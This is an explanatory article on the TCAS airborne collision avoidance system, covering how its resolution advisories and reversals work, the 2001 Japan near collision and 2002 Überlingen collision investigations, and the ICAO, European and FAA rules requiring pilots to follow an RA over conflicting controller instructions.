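Because the other aircraft may not fly as predicted, TCAS recalculates the vertical gap throughout the encounter and can change its advice. If climbing at 1,500 feet a minute will no longer be enough, it announces "Increase climb", and the required rate rises to 2,500 feet a minute. Its calculations assume that pilots will respond to this call in two and a half seconds and accelerate at about a third of g, because they are already manoeuvring.

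If a faster climb or descent in the same direction will not work, TCAS can issue a reversal, such as "Descend, descend NOW" after a climb advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, both advisories have to change. The unit with the lower Mode S address can start a reversal, and the other unit then follows. The two units can make only one such reversal in response to changes in the encounter. Version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse when both aircraft were climbing or descending together. Version 7.1 corrected this flaw after a near collision in Japan and the Überlingen accident.

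With several threats at once, TCAS looks for one manoeuvre that avoids them all, or combines limits such as "do not climb" and "do not descend". This may leave less than ALIM between some of the aircraft.

The RA ends once the aircraft start to move apart, or earlier if TCAS predicts with confidence that they will pass far enough apart horizontally. The crew then hear "Clear of conflict" and return to their clearance unless the controller gives them a new one. An RA can also disappear without this call, for example if TCAS loses track of the other aircraft or a terrain warning takes priority. The danger may remain, so the pilots should keep looking for the other aircraft and ask the controller for help.

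### Why TCAS never advises a turn

The bearing errors that make the traffic display a poor guide for pilots also make bearing a poor basis for advice to turn. At 8.9 nautical miles, the range at which the RA came in the worked example, a five-degree error would shift the other aircraft's apparent position sideways by about 0.8 nautical miles. Altitude reports come in steps of 100 feet or less, so advice to climb or descend is based on much better measurements than advice to turn would be.

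TCAS can give an RA even when it has no bearing for the other aircraft. It cannot then place the aircraft's symbol on the traffic display, so the display shows the aircraft's distance, relative height and vertical movement as text.

### Clearances, intentions and missing transponders

TCAS receives no information about clearances or either crew's intentions. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards FL 350, and another is level at FL 360. When they are 1,750 feet apart vertically, the vertical tau is 35 seconds. If they are also close enough in distance, the climbing aircraft's crew may get an RA, although they would have levelled off 15 seconds later with the planned 1,000 feet between the aircraft.

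The software partly compensates for this. The level aircraft uses a shorter vertical time limit, 25 seconds at this altitude, so its TCAS gives no RA until the vertical gap is 1,250 feet. By then the climbing aircraft is only 250 feet below its assigned level and has probably started to level off. The delay reduces unnecessary RAs, but it leaves less time to react if the climbing crew miss their level.

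TCAS cannot detect aircraft without a working transponder. If a transponder does not report altitude, TCAS can give only a TA, and above 15,500 feet it cannot give even that. A wrong altitude report can produce advice that looks sound but is based on a false position.

### Why the advice stops near the ground

TCAS withholds advice in stages as an aircraft nears the ground. It does not call "Increase descent" below 1,450 feet above the ground or "Descend" below 1,100 feet, and it gives no RAs below about 1,000 feet. That last limit is 900 feet when the aircraft is descending and 1,100 feet when it is climbing, and the gap keeps RAs from switching on and off around a single height. TAs continue below these limits, but the spoken "Traffic, traffic" stops below 400 feet on the way down and does not start until 600 feet on the way up.

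The NTSB traced the limits for RAs to the technology available when engineers designed TCAS. Aircraft on the ground waiting to take off could set off RAs in aircraft coming in to land. Mode C transponders report altitude but not whether the aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS has to infer it. It calculates the ground elevation from its own aircraft's pressure altitude and radio altimeter, which measures height above the surface. It treats any Mode C aircraft less than 360 feet above that elevation as on the ground. This works only if the terrain beneath the two aircraft is at roughly the same elevation.

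Mode S transponders made the problem much smaller, because they can report directly that an aircraft is on the ground. But the inhibit altitudes did not change, and the standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of TCAS II's successor, kept them. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, an NTSB presentation (Wagner, 2026), described them as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. Caution at low heights is still justified, because a descent could take an aircraft into the ground and some aircraft still have Mode C transponders. However, 900 feet is not necessarily the right limit for every kind of RA, and the NTSB's investigation of the Washington collision included simulations with a lower one.

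## Two investigations of contradictory instructions: Japan 2001 and Überlingen 2002

Near Detroit in 1992, one crew followed the controller, the other followed TCAS, and the two aircraft passed safely. Nearly nine years later, the crews of two airliners over Japan responded in the same conflicting way, and 100 people were injured. Seventeen months after that, it happened again over Überlingen, and everyone aboard both aircraft died. Investigators could reconstruct the last two encounters almost second by second from radar, radio and TCAS recordings.

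### The wrong flight number

On the afternoon of 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, was climbing away from Tokyo towards FL 390. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 aboard, was heading for Tokyo at FL 370. A trainee controller was handling both, with a supervisor beside him. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission concluded in July 2002 that both controllers had forgotten the DC-10. The trainee had accepted it while trying to reach a third aircraft, which was still on another frequency. Later the supervisor went over the trainee's earlier work with him, and neither rechecked the radar display.

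The conflict alert should have appeared three minutes before the aircraft lost separation. It came two and a half minutes late, about a minute before they passed each other, because the software could not account for the 747's left turn. The trainee meant to send the DC-10 down to FL 350 but gave the instruction to the 747, flight 907. Its crew read the instruction back with their own flight number, and neither controller noticed the mistake.

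The 747's TCAS issued an RA to climb at 15:54:35, three seconds after the trainee finished speaking. The controllers' recording picked up "Climb, climb, climb" behind the crew's readback. The captain had already switched off the autopilot and begun to reduce thrust, but the aircraft was still rising and did not begin to descend for another eight seconds. He kept to the descent, and told investigators that he could see the DC-10, that the controller knew the whole traffic situation, and that he feared a stall if he pulled up with so little thrust. But the manufacturer considered the 747 capable of the climb, and the commission pointed out that even without spare thrust the crew could have exchanged speed for height. The captain had probably never practised an RA near 37,000 feet, because the airline trained crews for them at 5,000 or 11,000 feet.

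Meanwhile, the DC-10's crew were following their own RA to descend. The trainee, who believed he had already told them to descend, saw that they were still level and twice told them to turn right. They did not respond, and their captain recalled no instruction from the controllers. The supervisor then took over the radio and told flight 957 to descend, but no such flight was in the area. With less than ten seconds left, she told the 747 to climb and got no answer.

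At the last moment the DC-10's pilots saw the 747 descending alongside them and pulled up, while the 747's captain pushed his plane's nose down to nearly 11 degrees below the horizon. People and serving carts in the 747's cabin flew up to the ceiling. Seven passengers and two cabin attendants suffered serious injuries, and 91 other people had minor ones. The captain estimated the vertical gap at 10 metres, and Fullbrook (2002) gave the same distance in a news report. Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, lists 20 to 60 metres vertically and 105 to 165 metres horizontally. These larger figures are probably more accurate, because the crews had only an instant to judge the distance.

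Investigators had to rely on the pilots' memories for what they said to each other, because the cockpit voice recorders kept only the last 30 minutes of sound and both aircraft flew on for longer than that. Late in the inquiry, the 747's first officer said he had warned the captain that the DC-10 was descending too. The captain said he had not been aware of any warning.

The commission found that the captain had not fully understood the danger of manoeuvring against an RA. It blamed this partly on training and on manuals that did not make the danger clear. ICAO's operating documents also did not explain what to do when an RA and a controller's instruction conflicted. The commission asked ICAO to state that pilots should then follow the RA, with few exceptions, and should tell the controller about it before the danger had passed. The DC-10's crew had reported their RA only after the danger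 had passed, as their company's rules allowed. Japan Airlines had already told its crews in September 2001 to comply with RAs immediately, but the commission adopted its recommendation to ICAO only on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen. The ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) still gave "follow the RA" as the most important lesson.

### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

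Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at FL 360, on paths that crossed almost at right angles. They were over Germany, but the Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for that airspace.

The fullest account of the collision is BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal accident investigation bureau. The crash and fire had destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's had stored data on both aircraft. In Universal Time, two hours behind local time, the last 50 seconds went as follows:

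| Time | Boeing 757 | Tupolev | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to FL 350 |
| 21:34:56 | "Descend, descend" | "Climb, climb", just as the pilot lowers the nose | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:34:59 | Has begun to descend | Co-pilot points out the advisory to climb | |
| 21:35:02 | | Pilot pulls back on the controls | |
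| 21:35:03 | | Crew acknowledge the repeated instruction | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:05 | Co-pilot sees the traffic | Pilot lowers the nose again | |
| 21:35:10 | "Increase descent" | | |
| 21:35:13 | | Instructor searches ahead and to the right | Says the traffic is to the right, when it is to the left |
| 21:35:19 | Crew report a "TCAS descent" | | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | | "Increase climb" | |
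| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute. Six seconds before the TA, the commander saw that the Boeing was at their height. BFU thought that after the TA the crew expected to have to manoeuvre, so the controller's instruction to descend made sense to them. The instructor in the right-hand seat, whom BFU regarded as the pilot in command, told the commander to descend before the controller had finished speaking.

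When the RA sounded, the co-pilot, who had no duties on this flight, objected, "It says: 'climb'." The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The co-pilot asked, "Descend?" Three seconds after the co-pilot's first remark, the commander pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. The BFU thought he was only correcting a descent he had begun too sharply, though he may have been starting to obey the RA.

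The disagreement had kept the crew from acknowledging the first instruction, so the controller repeated it more firmly. This ended the discussion and seemed to confirm the instructor's decision. The controller then told the crew that the traffic was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at ten o'clock, ahead and to the left. The instructor asked where it was, and the co-pilot said it was on the left. When TCAS called "Increase climb", only the co-pilot commented. The commander began to pull up five seconds before the collision.

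The Boeing's crew did what their training required. The co-pilot had just left his seat for the lavatory, but the captain began the descent within the five seconds that TCAS allows. The crew took 23 seconds to report the RA, which the BFU considered too long in general, but other transmissions had kept the frequency busy until then. The Boeing's crew shared that frequency with the Tupolev and could have heard the controller tell it to descend, but the instruction did not give the Tupolev's position and ended as their own RA began.

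Neither crew could have judged the danger by eye. At the time of the RA, each aircraft spanned about eight minutes of arc as seen from the other's cockpit, less than the twelve that American investigators had suggested a pilot needs to identify an aircraft. In the dark, each crew could see only the other aircraft's lights, from which they could tell little about its height or path.

### One controller at two workstations

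Two controllers were on duty in Zurich that night. At about 21:15 one of them went to rest in a lounge, out of calling distance. He would normally have returned when traffic picked up in the morning, and managers had tolerated this arrangement for years. The controller who stayed had an assistant, but she was not qualified to control traffic.

Technicians were meanwhile changing the computer system to reorganise the upper airspace. The controller's workstation was running on a backup radar system, which did not match aircraft to their flight plans automatically. Under the rules, he had to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart instead of five. The backup system also had no visual conflict alert. The normal system would have displayed an alert two minutes before the aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. They came that close at about 21:34:59, so the alert would probably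 have appeared at about 21:33. To keep the aircraft properly separated, the controller needed to tell the Tupolev by 21:33:49 to descend, so the alert could have given him enough time. An audible alarm went off at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it.

The controller's main telephone lines had been out of service since 21:23, and the backup system had a fault. At 21:33:24 a conflict alert appeared at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe, where controllers tried eleven times to call Zurich. They did not consider a warning on the international emergency frequency, because the rules required them to coordinate first with the controller they could not reach. The main telephone system was technically ready again at 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller in Zurich. He did not answer the four calls that came in before the collision.

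The controller was also guiding a late Airbus A320 into Friedrichshafen airport, on a separate frequency at the next workstation. He tried seven times to telephone the airport, which took up much of his attention. The printed flight plans did not list a point where the Boeing and the Tupolev would cross. The Tupolev's crew had first called him at 21:30:11, when the aircraft were still about 64 nautical miles apart, but he had not noticed that both were at FL 360.

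Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus, which had just called again. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing at FL 359, still within the normal tolerance for level flight. The next update, at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision, was the first to show clearly that the Boeing was descending.

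The official instructions for the work did not explain which equipment the controllers would lose. The controllers had not read them, although they had time to. The BFU thought their not reading them made little difference, because the instructions left out what the controllers most needed to know. Two extra staff members were present, one to coordinate with the technicians and one to manage the systems, but nobody had told the controller about these roles.

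### The causes and the manuals

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft separated, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after a TCAS instruction to climb. The BFU also named two systemic causes. The Swiss air traffic control company's management had failed to ensure that controllers staffed every open workstation and had tolerated one-person night shifts, and aviation authorities had introduced TCAS with incomplete and partly contradictory rules.

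The Tupolev's operations manual contradicted itself. One passage called lookout and obedience to controllers the most important means of avoiding a collision, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA. A table of responses described the climb as a recommendation. The TCAS manufacturer's guide told pilots to respond to an RA without delay, but called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller had priority. ICAO's procedures also left the choice of action to the pilot's best judgement.

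A Russian right-of-way rule also favoured a descent. When two aircraft were on a collision course at the same level, a pilot who saw the other aircraft on the left was to descend, and one who saw it on the right was to climb. The Tupolev's crew had the Boeing on their left. German rules applied over Überlingen, and BFU concluded that right-of-way rules had played no practical part because the crews could not judge each other's paths. But the Russian rule, like the manual, makes the Tupolev crew's decision to descend easier to understand.

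Their experience with TCAS was also limited. They had completed a course and passed a test, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS. In the first half of 2002 the commander had made only twelve flights abroad in aircraft equipped with it, and the instructor only four. Neither had ever followed a real RA. By contrast, the Boeing's captain had practised RAs in a simulator a week before the accident.

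The controller answered all of the BFU's questions in four interviews. A man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed him in February 2004, three months before the BFU published its findings.

Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), an independent study within EUROCONTROL's safety programme, argued that the inquiry had started its account too late. BFU's summary timeline begins at 21:21:50 and concentrates on the two cockpits. Johnson extended it back to 17:50, when the controllers came on duty, but thought even this was too late because the problems began when managers planned the computer work. He also thought BFU had said too little about how the company should have assessed the risks of taking so much equipment out of service at once.

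Johnson also compared BFU's 19 recommendations with its list of causes. Most matched, and some dealt with problems in the investigation itself. But the recommendations on planning maintenance and on backup telephones matched no cause that BFU had named. He found that the Swiss organisations had sound safety procedures on paper but lacked the people and experience to carry them out. They had also failed to learn from two earlier near misses with similarities to the accident. Johnson's criticism adds to BFU's account of the control room but does not change its account of the final minute.

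### Whether following both RAs would have prevented the collision

A EUROCONTROL team simulated the encounter three times, using three sources of data and two analysis tools. According to the BFU, the team found that both TCAS units had worked as designed and that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first RAs accurately.

The recorded heights support this. At 21:35:10 the Boeing was descending at about 1,500 feet a minute. At that rate it would have lost another 550 feet by 21:35:32, on top of the 40 to 165 feet it had already lost. It would have passed roughly 600 to 700 feet below the Tupolev even if the Tupolev had stayed level, and a climb by the Tupolev would have widened the gap. The Tupolev's crew had only just begun to descend when the RA sounded, so they had time to change direction.

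The same figures show that the controller's instruction could also have prevented the collision, although it came too late to maintain the required separation throughout. The Boeing had been at about 36,000 feet and the collision happened at 34,890, so if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended as it did, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while the Boeing's crew followed their collision avoidance system's advice to descend.

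The accident therefore does not prove that an RA is always better than a controller's instruction. The stronger argument for following the RA is that TCAS coordinates its advice to both aircraft, whereas the controller had spoken to only one crew and did not know what the other was doing. BFU argued that TCAS makes sense only if all crews rely on it, and that an RA leaves no time to check with the controller. In October 2002, well before it finished its investigation, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow RAs even when a controller gives conflicting instructions.

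The two accident inquiries establish that trained crews can follow opposite plans even when TCAS works as designed, and they also exposed a flaw in that design. They cannot show how often RAs prevent collisions, or how often pilots ignore RAs without harm. Investigators examined these encounters because they went badly, and many successful RAs never lead to such an inquiry.

### Why TCAS did not reverse its advice

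Once both aircraft were descending, a reversal might have saved them. The Tupolev would have received an RA to descend, which its crew were already doing, and the Boeing one to climb. But under version 7.0 of the software, which both aircraft carried, TCAS could reverse an RA only if all of these conditions held:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first RA.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.
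- The new direction would give a larger vertical gap than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. BFU said only that the encounter did not meet the conditions, but the recorded heights suggest that the last condition was not met. For a reversal, the Tupolev had to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing. It had started about 50 feet above. The altitudes were stored in steps of 128 feet, and at several moments the Tupolev's was one step lower than the Boeing's, so it had probably dropped below the Boeing. But the two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, and eight seconds before the collision they were still less than 100 feet apart in height. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates accidents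 in Russia and several neighbouring countries, separately calculated the Tupolev's height and vertical speed, but BFU could not determine how accurate the calculation was.

The 100-foot condition was a serious weakness because it blocked a reversal when two aircraft were descending together at nearly the same height, which is when the danger is greatest. Each TCAS unit instead issued an advisory to manoeuvre harder in the original direction. The Boeing's crew obeyed "Increase descent", which reduced the gap between the aircraft.

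The Japanese jets had also descended together, mostly within about 100 feet of each other in altitude. There too, TCAS strengthened both RAs but did not reverse either. The 747 received "Increase climb" only about five seconds before the aircraft passed.

Engineers had developed a correction, change proposal CP 112, before the collision over Überlingen. When the EUROCONTROL team replayed the encounter with this change, TCAS reversed the RAs. The aircraft then passed with enough vertical separation if the Boeing's crew followed the new instruction to climb.

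Version 7.1 includes a later form of this correction. TCAS now checks whether both aircraft are moving as advised. If one crew is manoeuvring against its RA, TCAS can reverse the advice so that the complying crew moves the other way. It can also reverse an RA when the other aircraft has no TCAS and moves in the same vertical direction.

Over Überlingen, the Tupolev's TCAS had the lower Mode S address, so it would have had to start the reversal. The Boeing's pilots would then have had only seconds to stop a descent they had just steepened and begin to climb. The Tupolev's crew would have had to keep descending, although their co-pilot had been urging them to climb. If they had begun to climb then, both aircraft would have been climbing, and TCAS could not have reversed the coordinated advice a second time.

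## The rules on which instruction a pilot must follow

In August 1997, five years before the Überlingen collision, ICAO sent its member states training objectives for pilots. These included the criterion that a pilot whose RA conflicts with a controller's instruction "should follow the RA". But this was the twelfth of fourteen criteria for practising RAs, in an attachment to a letter, and ICAO's main operating procedures for pilots did not include it.

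### What crews could read before 2003

ICAO had spread its provisions across several documents, which BFU compared after the collision. Annex 2, the rules of the air, let pilots depart from right-of-way rules to follow an RA but did not require them to follow it. The flight procedures, Doc 8168, described ACAS as "intended to assist pilots" and let them use their best judgement. The procedures required a pilot who had left a clearance because of an RA to return to it promptly, so ICAO clearly expected some crews to leave their clearances. They did not specify what a crew should do if a controller's instruction conflicted with an RA. The plainest warning, that manoeuvres opposite to an RA "must be avoided", was in Annex 10, which mainly contains technical specifications for equipment.

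The training objectives contradicted Doc 8168, which gave pilots "full authority" to choose what to do. The objectives told airlines to specify when a crew could disregard a resolution advisory (RA) and not to leave this to the crew's discretion.

Doc 4444, the controllers' procedures, prohibited controllers from changing an aircraft's flight path once its pilot had reported an RA manoeuvre. Until then, they were to treat the aircraft as if it had no ACAS. A controller who had not heard about an RA therefore followed the rules by giving an instruction to avoid other traffic, and Doc 8168 allowed the crew to obey it.

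The TCAS manufacturer's pilot guide called the system a "backup" but told pilots to follow an RA that conflicted with their current clearance, unless they invoked "Emergency Pilot Authority". Flight International overstated the guide's position when it reported that the guide gave controllers' instructions precedence over an RA.

The Tupolev's manual ranked obedience to controllers above TCAS and also told crews to "get contact with the conflicting traffic" before following an RA. If this meant seeing the other aircraft, it gave a crew flying at night another reason to hesitate. The aviation news service FlightGlobal reported that Russian procedure put the controller first and that both crews over Überlingen had followed their own countries' procedures. This is only partly true of the Tupolev's crew, because their manual also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an RA.

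American and western European guidance was clearer. In October 2001 the FAA advised pilots to follow an RA immediately unless this would endanger the flight or they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could keep clear of it. A controller's instruction was not among the exceptions. The Boeing's operator based its training on this advice. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had repeated ICAO's 1997 sentence in a leaflet in 1998. Neither document bound either crew. German law, which applied over Überlingen, called RAs "recommendations", and BFU thought pilots could take this to mean they were free to disregard them.

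### The changes of 2002 and 2003

ICAO responded before BFU had finished its investigation. In *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*, a letter of 30 August 2002, it asked states to act urgently to ensure that national rules and airline manuals stressed that crews must follow an RA "even if ATC issues conflicting instructions", and that airlines trained and tested their pilots in doing so. The letter reprinted training objectives from 1997, which may be why BFU dated it to that year and listed it among the documents published before the collision.

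ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the binding changes that came the next year. On 13 March 2003, ICAO's council adopted a standard that required every airline's operations manual to cover collision avoidance and the use of ACAS, including training. It took effect on 27 November 2003. The council also approved new flight procedures for that year and moved the training guidance into Doc 8168.

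The new text, *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, finally covered the conflict directly. It required pilots to follow the RA immediately "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and not to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. It kept the clause about the pilot's best judgement, which FlightGlobal had pointed out would let pilots ignore even a clear procedure. Pilots can still depart from the procedure for a good reason, but a controller's contrary instruction is no longer sufficient.

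In May 2004 BFU asked ICAO to make the rule forbid continuing a climb or descent opposite to an RA, as well as starting one. The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend when their RA sounded, so they could have thought they were only continuing a manoeuvre. ICAO covered this case in an explanatory note, warning against a "lack of manoeuvres" that left an aircraft moving the wrong way.

The central sentence still appears, almost word for word, in *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, a guide by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA that draws on ICAO's provisions. ICAO's training guidelines are now in Volume III of Doc 8168, according to *Follow the TCAS RA*, a bulletin from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations. ICAO did not expect ACAS X to require changes to the flight procedures, because it presents its advisories in the same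 way as TCAS.

### What pilots must do now

In Europe the sequence is law, under rule SERA.11014 of the Standardised European Rules of the Air. Britain has kept the rule, and its regulator publishes the text as *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. The American equivalent, the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), is advisory circular AC 90-120. The FAA issued it on 20 November 2024 to replace a circular from 2011. It is guidance and does not have the force of law, but it sets out much the same steps:

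1. Follow the RA immediately, even if it conflicts with a clearance or a new instruction.
2. Do not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.
3. Follow any change in the RA promptly, and depart from the clearance no more than necessary.
4. If the RA requires a departure from the clearance, tell the controller as soon as workload allows.
5. After "Clear of conflict", return promptly to the clearance, or accept a new one, and tell the controller.

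In the United States, a pilot reports an RA by naming the control facility and the aircraft, then saying "TCAS RA". In 2003 ICAO asked pilots to also say in which direction they were departing from their clearance, but the American phrase does not include this and SERA.11014 does not require it. A controller may therefore know that a crew is following an RA but not whether the aircraft is climbing or descending.

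The RA takes precedence only over the vertical part of an instruction. European operating rules state this explicitly, according to *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*. If a controller tells a crew to turn left and climb, and the RA is to descend, the crew can turn left while descending. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, a controller may order an aircraft to break away from its approach. The FAA likewise advises the crew to make the controller's turn but climb or descend as TCAS directs.

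ICAO and the FAA both give stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings precedence over an RA, because following the RA could worsen the danger that triggered the warning. The FAA also reminds crews to watch for high ground, because many instrument procedures and clearances are meant to keep aircraft away from it.

A climb RA is harder to follow when an aircraft is near its maximum altitude. In the near collision over Japan, the 747's captain descended despite an RA to climb, partly because he feared a stall. The FAA now advises crews to follow a climb RA at maximum altitude unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. FlightGlobal reported on a safety notice that told pilots to "climb at least a little" and not to descend. Even a small climb keeps the aircraft out of the airspace where TCAS may be sending the other one.

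### What happens to the controller's responsibility

Once a pilot reports an RA, European controllers must stop trying to change the aircraft's flight path. American controllers have more latitude:

| | Europe, SERA.11014 | United States, AC 90-120 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions after the pilot reports an RA | None that would change the flight path until the pilot reports "Clear of conflict" | None contrary to the RA, but other instructions and safety alerts may continue |
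| Responsibility for separation ends | When the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow the RA, or the pilot reports an RA | When a crew that has reported an RA begins to manoeuvre |
| Responsibility returns | When the controller acknowledges that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or that it is returning and the crew have accepted a new clearance | When the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude, or the required separation exists again after the crew report the manoeuvre complete or carry out a new clearance |

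The European wording matches ICAO's current Doc 4444, which *ATCO Actions in Case of Loss of Separation* quotes. In 2002 the controller's responsibility ended only when the aircraft departed from its clearance. ICAO has since changed the rule so that the pilot's report can also end it.

In Europe, a controller's responsibility can end when an aircraft leaves its clearance, before the controller knows about the RA. The controller may then keep giving instructions that the crew must not follow. Under the American wording, until the crew reports the RA, the controller remains responsible for separating an aircraft that is already following it. The difference could matter in court. In *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*, the legal services of EUROCONTROL and DFS, the German air traffic control company, concluded that "responsible for providing separation" has a legal meaning as well as an operational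 one.

### Why not put the controller first?

The best argument for following the controller is that the controller may see traffic that TCAS does not. A controller's radar may show an aircraft whose transponder is not working, which TCAS cannot detect, so an RA could send an airliner towards it. TCAS can also send an aircraft towards one that it does detect. ICAO's training objectives warned that TCAS considers only the aircraft it currently classes as threats when it chooses an RA. It changes the advice if another becomes a threat, but by then there is less time. The FAA tells pilots that following an RA also assures avoidance of other aircraft with altitude-reporting transponders, but ICAO's description is closer to how TCAS works.

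This wider picture is most useful to controllers earlier in a conflict. When an RA sounds, little time is left, and the controller's altitude data may be older than the data TCAS is using. The controller may also not be in radio contact with the other aircraft.

Coordination is a more important reason to follow the RA. A crew that ignores an RA gives up its own protection and leaves the other aircraft less protected than if the first had carried no ACAS. ICAO made this point in 1997, and the British regulator still includes it in its training guidance, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*. Against an aircraft without ACAS, TCAS can select whichever direction works better. Once two units have coordinated opposite directions, each is largely restricted to its own, and the plan fails if one crew flies opposite to its RA.

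It is also hard to write a workable rule that puts the controller first. If it applied to every clearance, a crew assigned to FL 360 could not climb or descend without permission, even to avoid a collision, and TCAS would be almost useless. If it applied only to new instructions, a crew that had just received one would obey the controller while the other crew followed its RA, as happened over Überlingen.

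A case in a EUROCONTROL bulletin (2007) shows the present rule working. A controller trying to resolve a conflict told the crew of a Boeing 737 to climb immediately, but their RA was to descend. The other aircraft, an Airbus A320, received an RA to climb. Both crews followed their RAs and reported them, and the controller acknowledged the reports without giving further instructions. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally. If the 737's crew had obeyed the controller, both aircraft would have been climbing.

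This argument is weaker when the other aircraft has no TCAS, because there is no coordinated plan to break and the other pilot may be following an instruction from the same controller. But a crew may not know whether the other aircraft has TCAS, and has no time to find out. A single rule for every RA is therefore safer than one that depends on the other aircraft's equipment.

### When the pilot can see the other aircraft

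The United States still lets a crew disregard an RA if they can see the other aircraft and are certain they will stay clear of it. This exception has some appeal because RAs can sound when aircraft are properly separated, for example on parallel approaches, and a pilot with a clear view may know that no manoeuvre is needed. Pilots also keep the final responsibility for avoiding a collision under both the FAA's guidance and the European rule *SERA.3201 General*.

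But pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and they find it hard to judge another aircraft's height by eye, especially at cruising altitude without a clear horizon. Even if they judge its present position correctly, it may be about to manoeuvre in response to its own RA. The FAA therefore limits the exception to cases where the crew are certain they have found the right aircraft and that it poses no danger. It also discourages crews from calling an unwanted RA a nuisance, because they may not be able to tell during the encounter whether the threat is real.

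The European rule, SERA.11014, has no exception for visual contact. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned that crews might read some aircraft manuals as permitting them to disregard an RA because of what they could see. The European rule is the safer of the two because an unnecessary climb or descent usually does little harm, whereas a pilot who misidentifies the traffic may have no time to correct the mistake. Even correct identification may not prevent a conflict: the 747's captain over Japan could see the DC-10 but still descended at the same time as it did.

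Crews do not always follow these rules. The FAA acknowledges that pilots may hesitate to follow an RA because they are reluctant to leave a clearance or fear that the agency will question them afterwards. Years after ICAO settled the order of precedence, a EUROCONTROL study of twelve months of flights over central Europe found that crews had flown only 38 per cent of RAs correctly, according to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight operations staff.

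## Collisions where the system was absent, switched off or misinformed

The rule to follow an RA helps only if an RA sounds. That requires a working TCAS II on the crew's own aircraft and, on the other aircraft, a transponder that replies with the correct altitude. The FAA's booklet on TCAS II sets out the alerts that different combinations of equipment can give:

| Equipment on the other aircraft | Alerts from TCAS I | Alerts from TCAS II |
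|---|---|---|
| No working transponder | None | None |
| Transponder without altitude reports | TA | TA |
| Transponder with altitude reports | TA | TA and RA |
| TCAS I | TA | TA and RA |
| TCAS II | TA | TA and coordinated RA |

One TCAS II unit can protect both aircraft in an encounter, because the crew who have it can move out of the way even if the other crew do nothing. An equipped airliner may still lack this protection at times, because TCAS can be out of service or set to give only traffic advisories, and it withholds resolution advisories near the ground.

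### Neither aircraft had TCAS

On 12 November 1996 a Saudi Arabian Boeing 747 was climbing away from Delhi while a Kazakh Ilyushin Il-76 descended towards the city on the same airway. The controller told the 747 to stay at 14,000 feet and the Il-76 at 15,000, so they would pass 1,000 feet apart. The Il-76 kept descending, and the two aircraft collided near Charkhi Dadri at about 14,000 feet. All 349 people aboard died, 312 on the 747 and 37 on the Il-76.

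The Indian government appointed a Delhi High Court judge to investigate. *Report of Court of Inquiry on Mid-Air Collision* (Lahoti, 1997) named the Il-76's unauthorised descent as the root cause. The controller had told its crew about traffic eight miles away at "level one four zero". Lahoti concluded that everyone in the cockpit except the radio operator took this as permission to descend to that level.

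Nobody else could have noticed the mistake. Delhi had no secondary radar, which reads altitude from transponders, so the controller relied on the altitudes crews reported. The Il-76's crew had reported reaching 15,000 feet when their aircraft was still at about 16,400. Cloud hid the two aircraft from each other.

TCAS on the 747 alone might have prevented the collision, provided the Il-76's transponder reported altitude. At that height an RA can come up to 30 seconds before the closest approach, whereas the Il-76's crew recognised the danger only about 18 seconds before impact. Lahoti's report said that devices to help a crew keep to their assigned altitude would have greatly improved the chances of avoiding the collision, but it did not say that TCAS might have prevented it. It did recommend collision avoidance systems for all public transport aircraft. India had by then decided to require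 them from 1 January 1999, four years before ICAO's first worldwide deadline.

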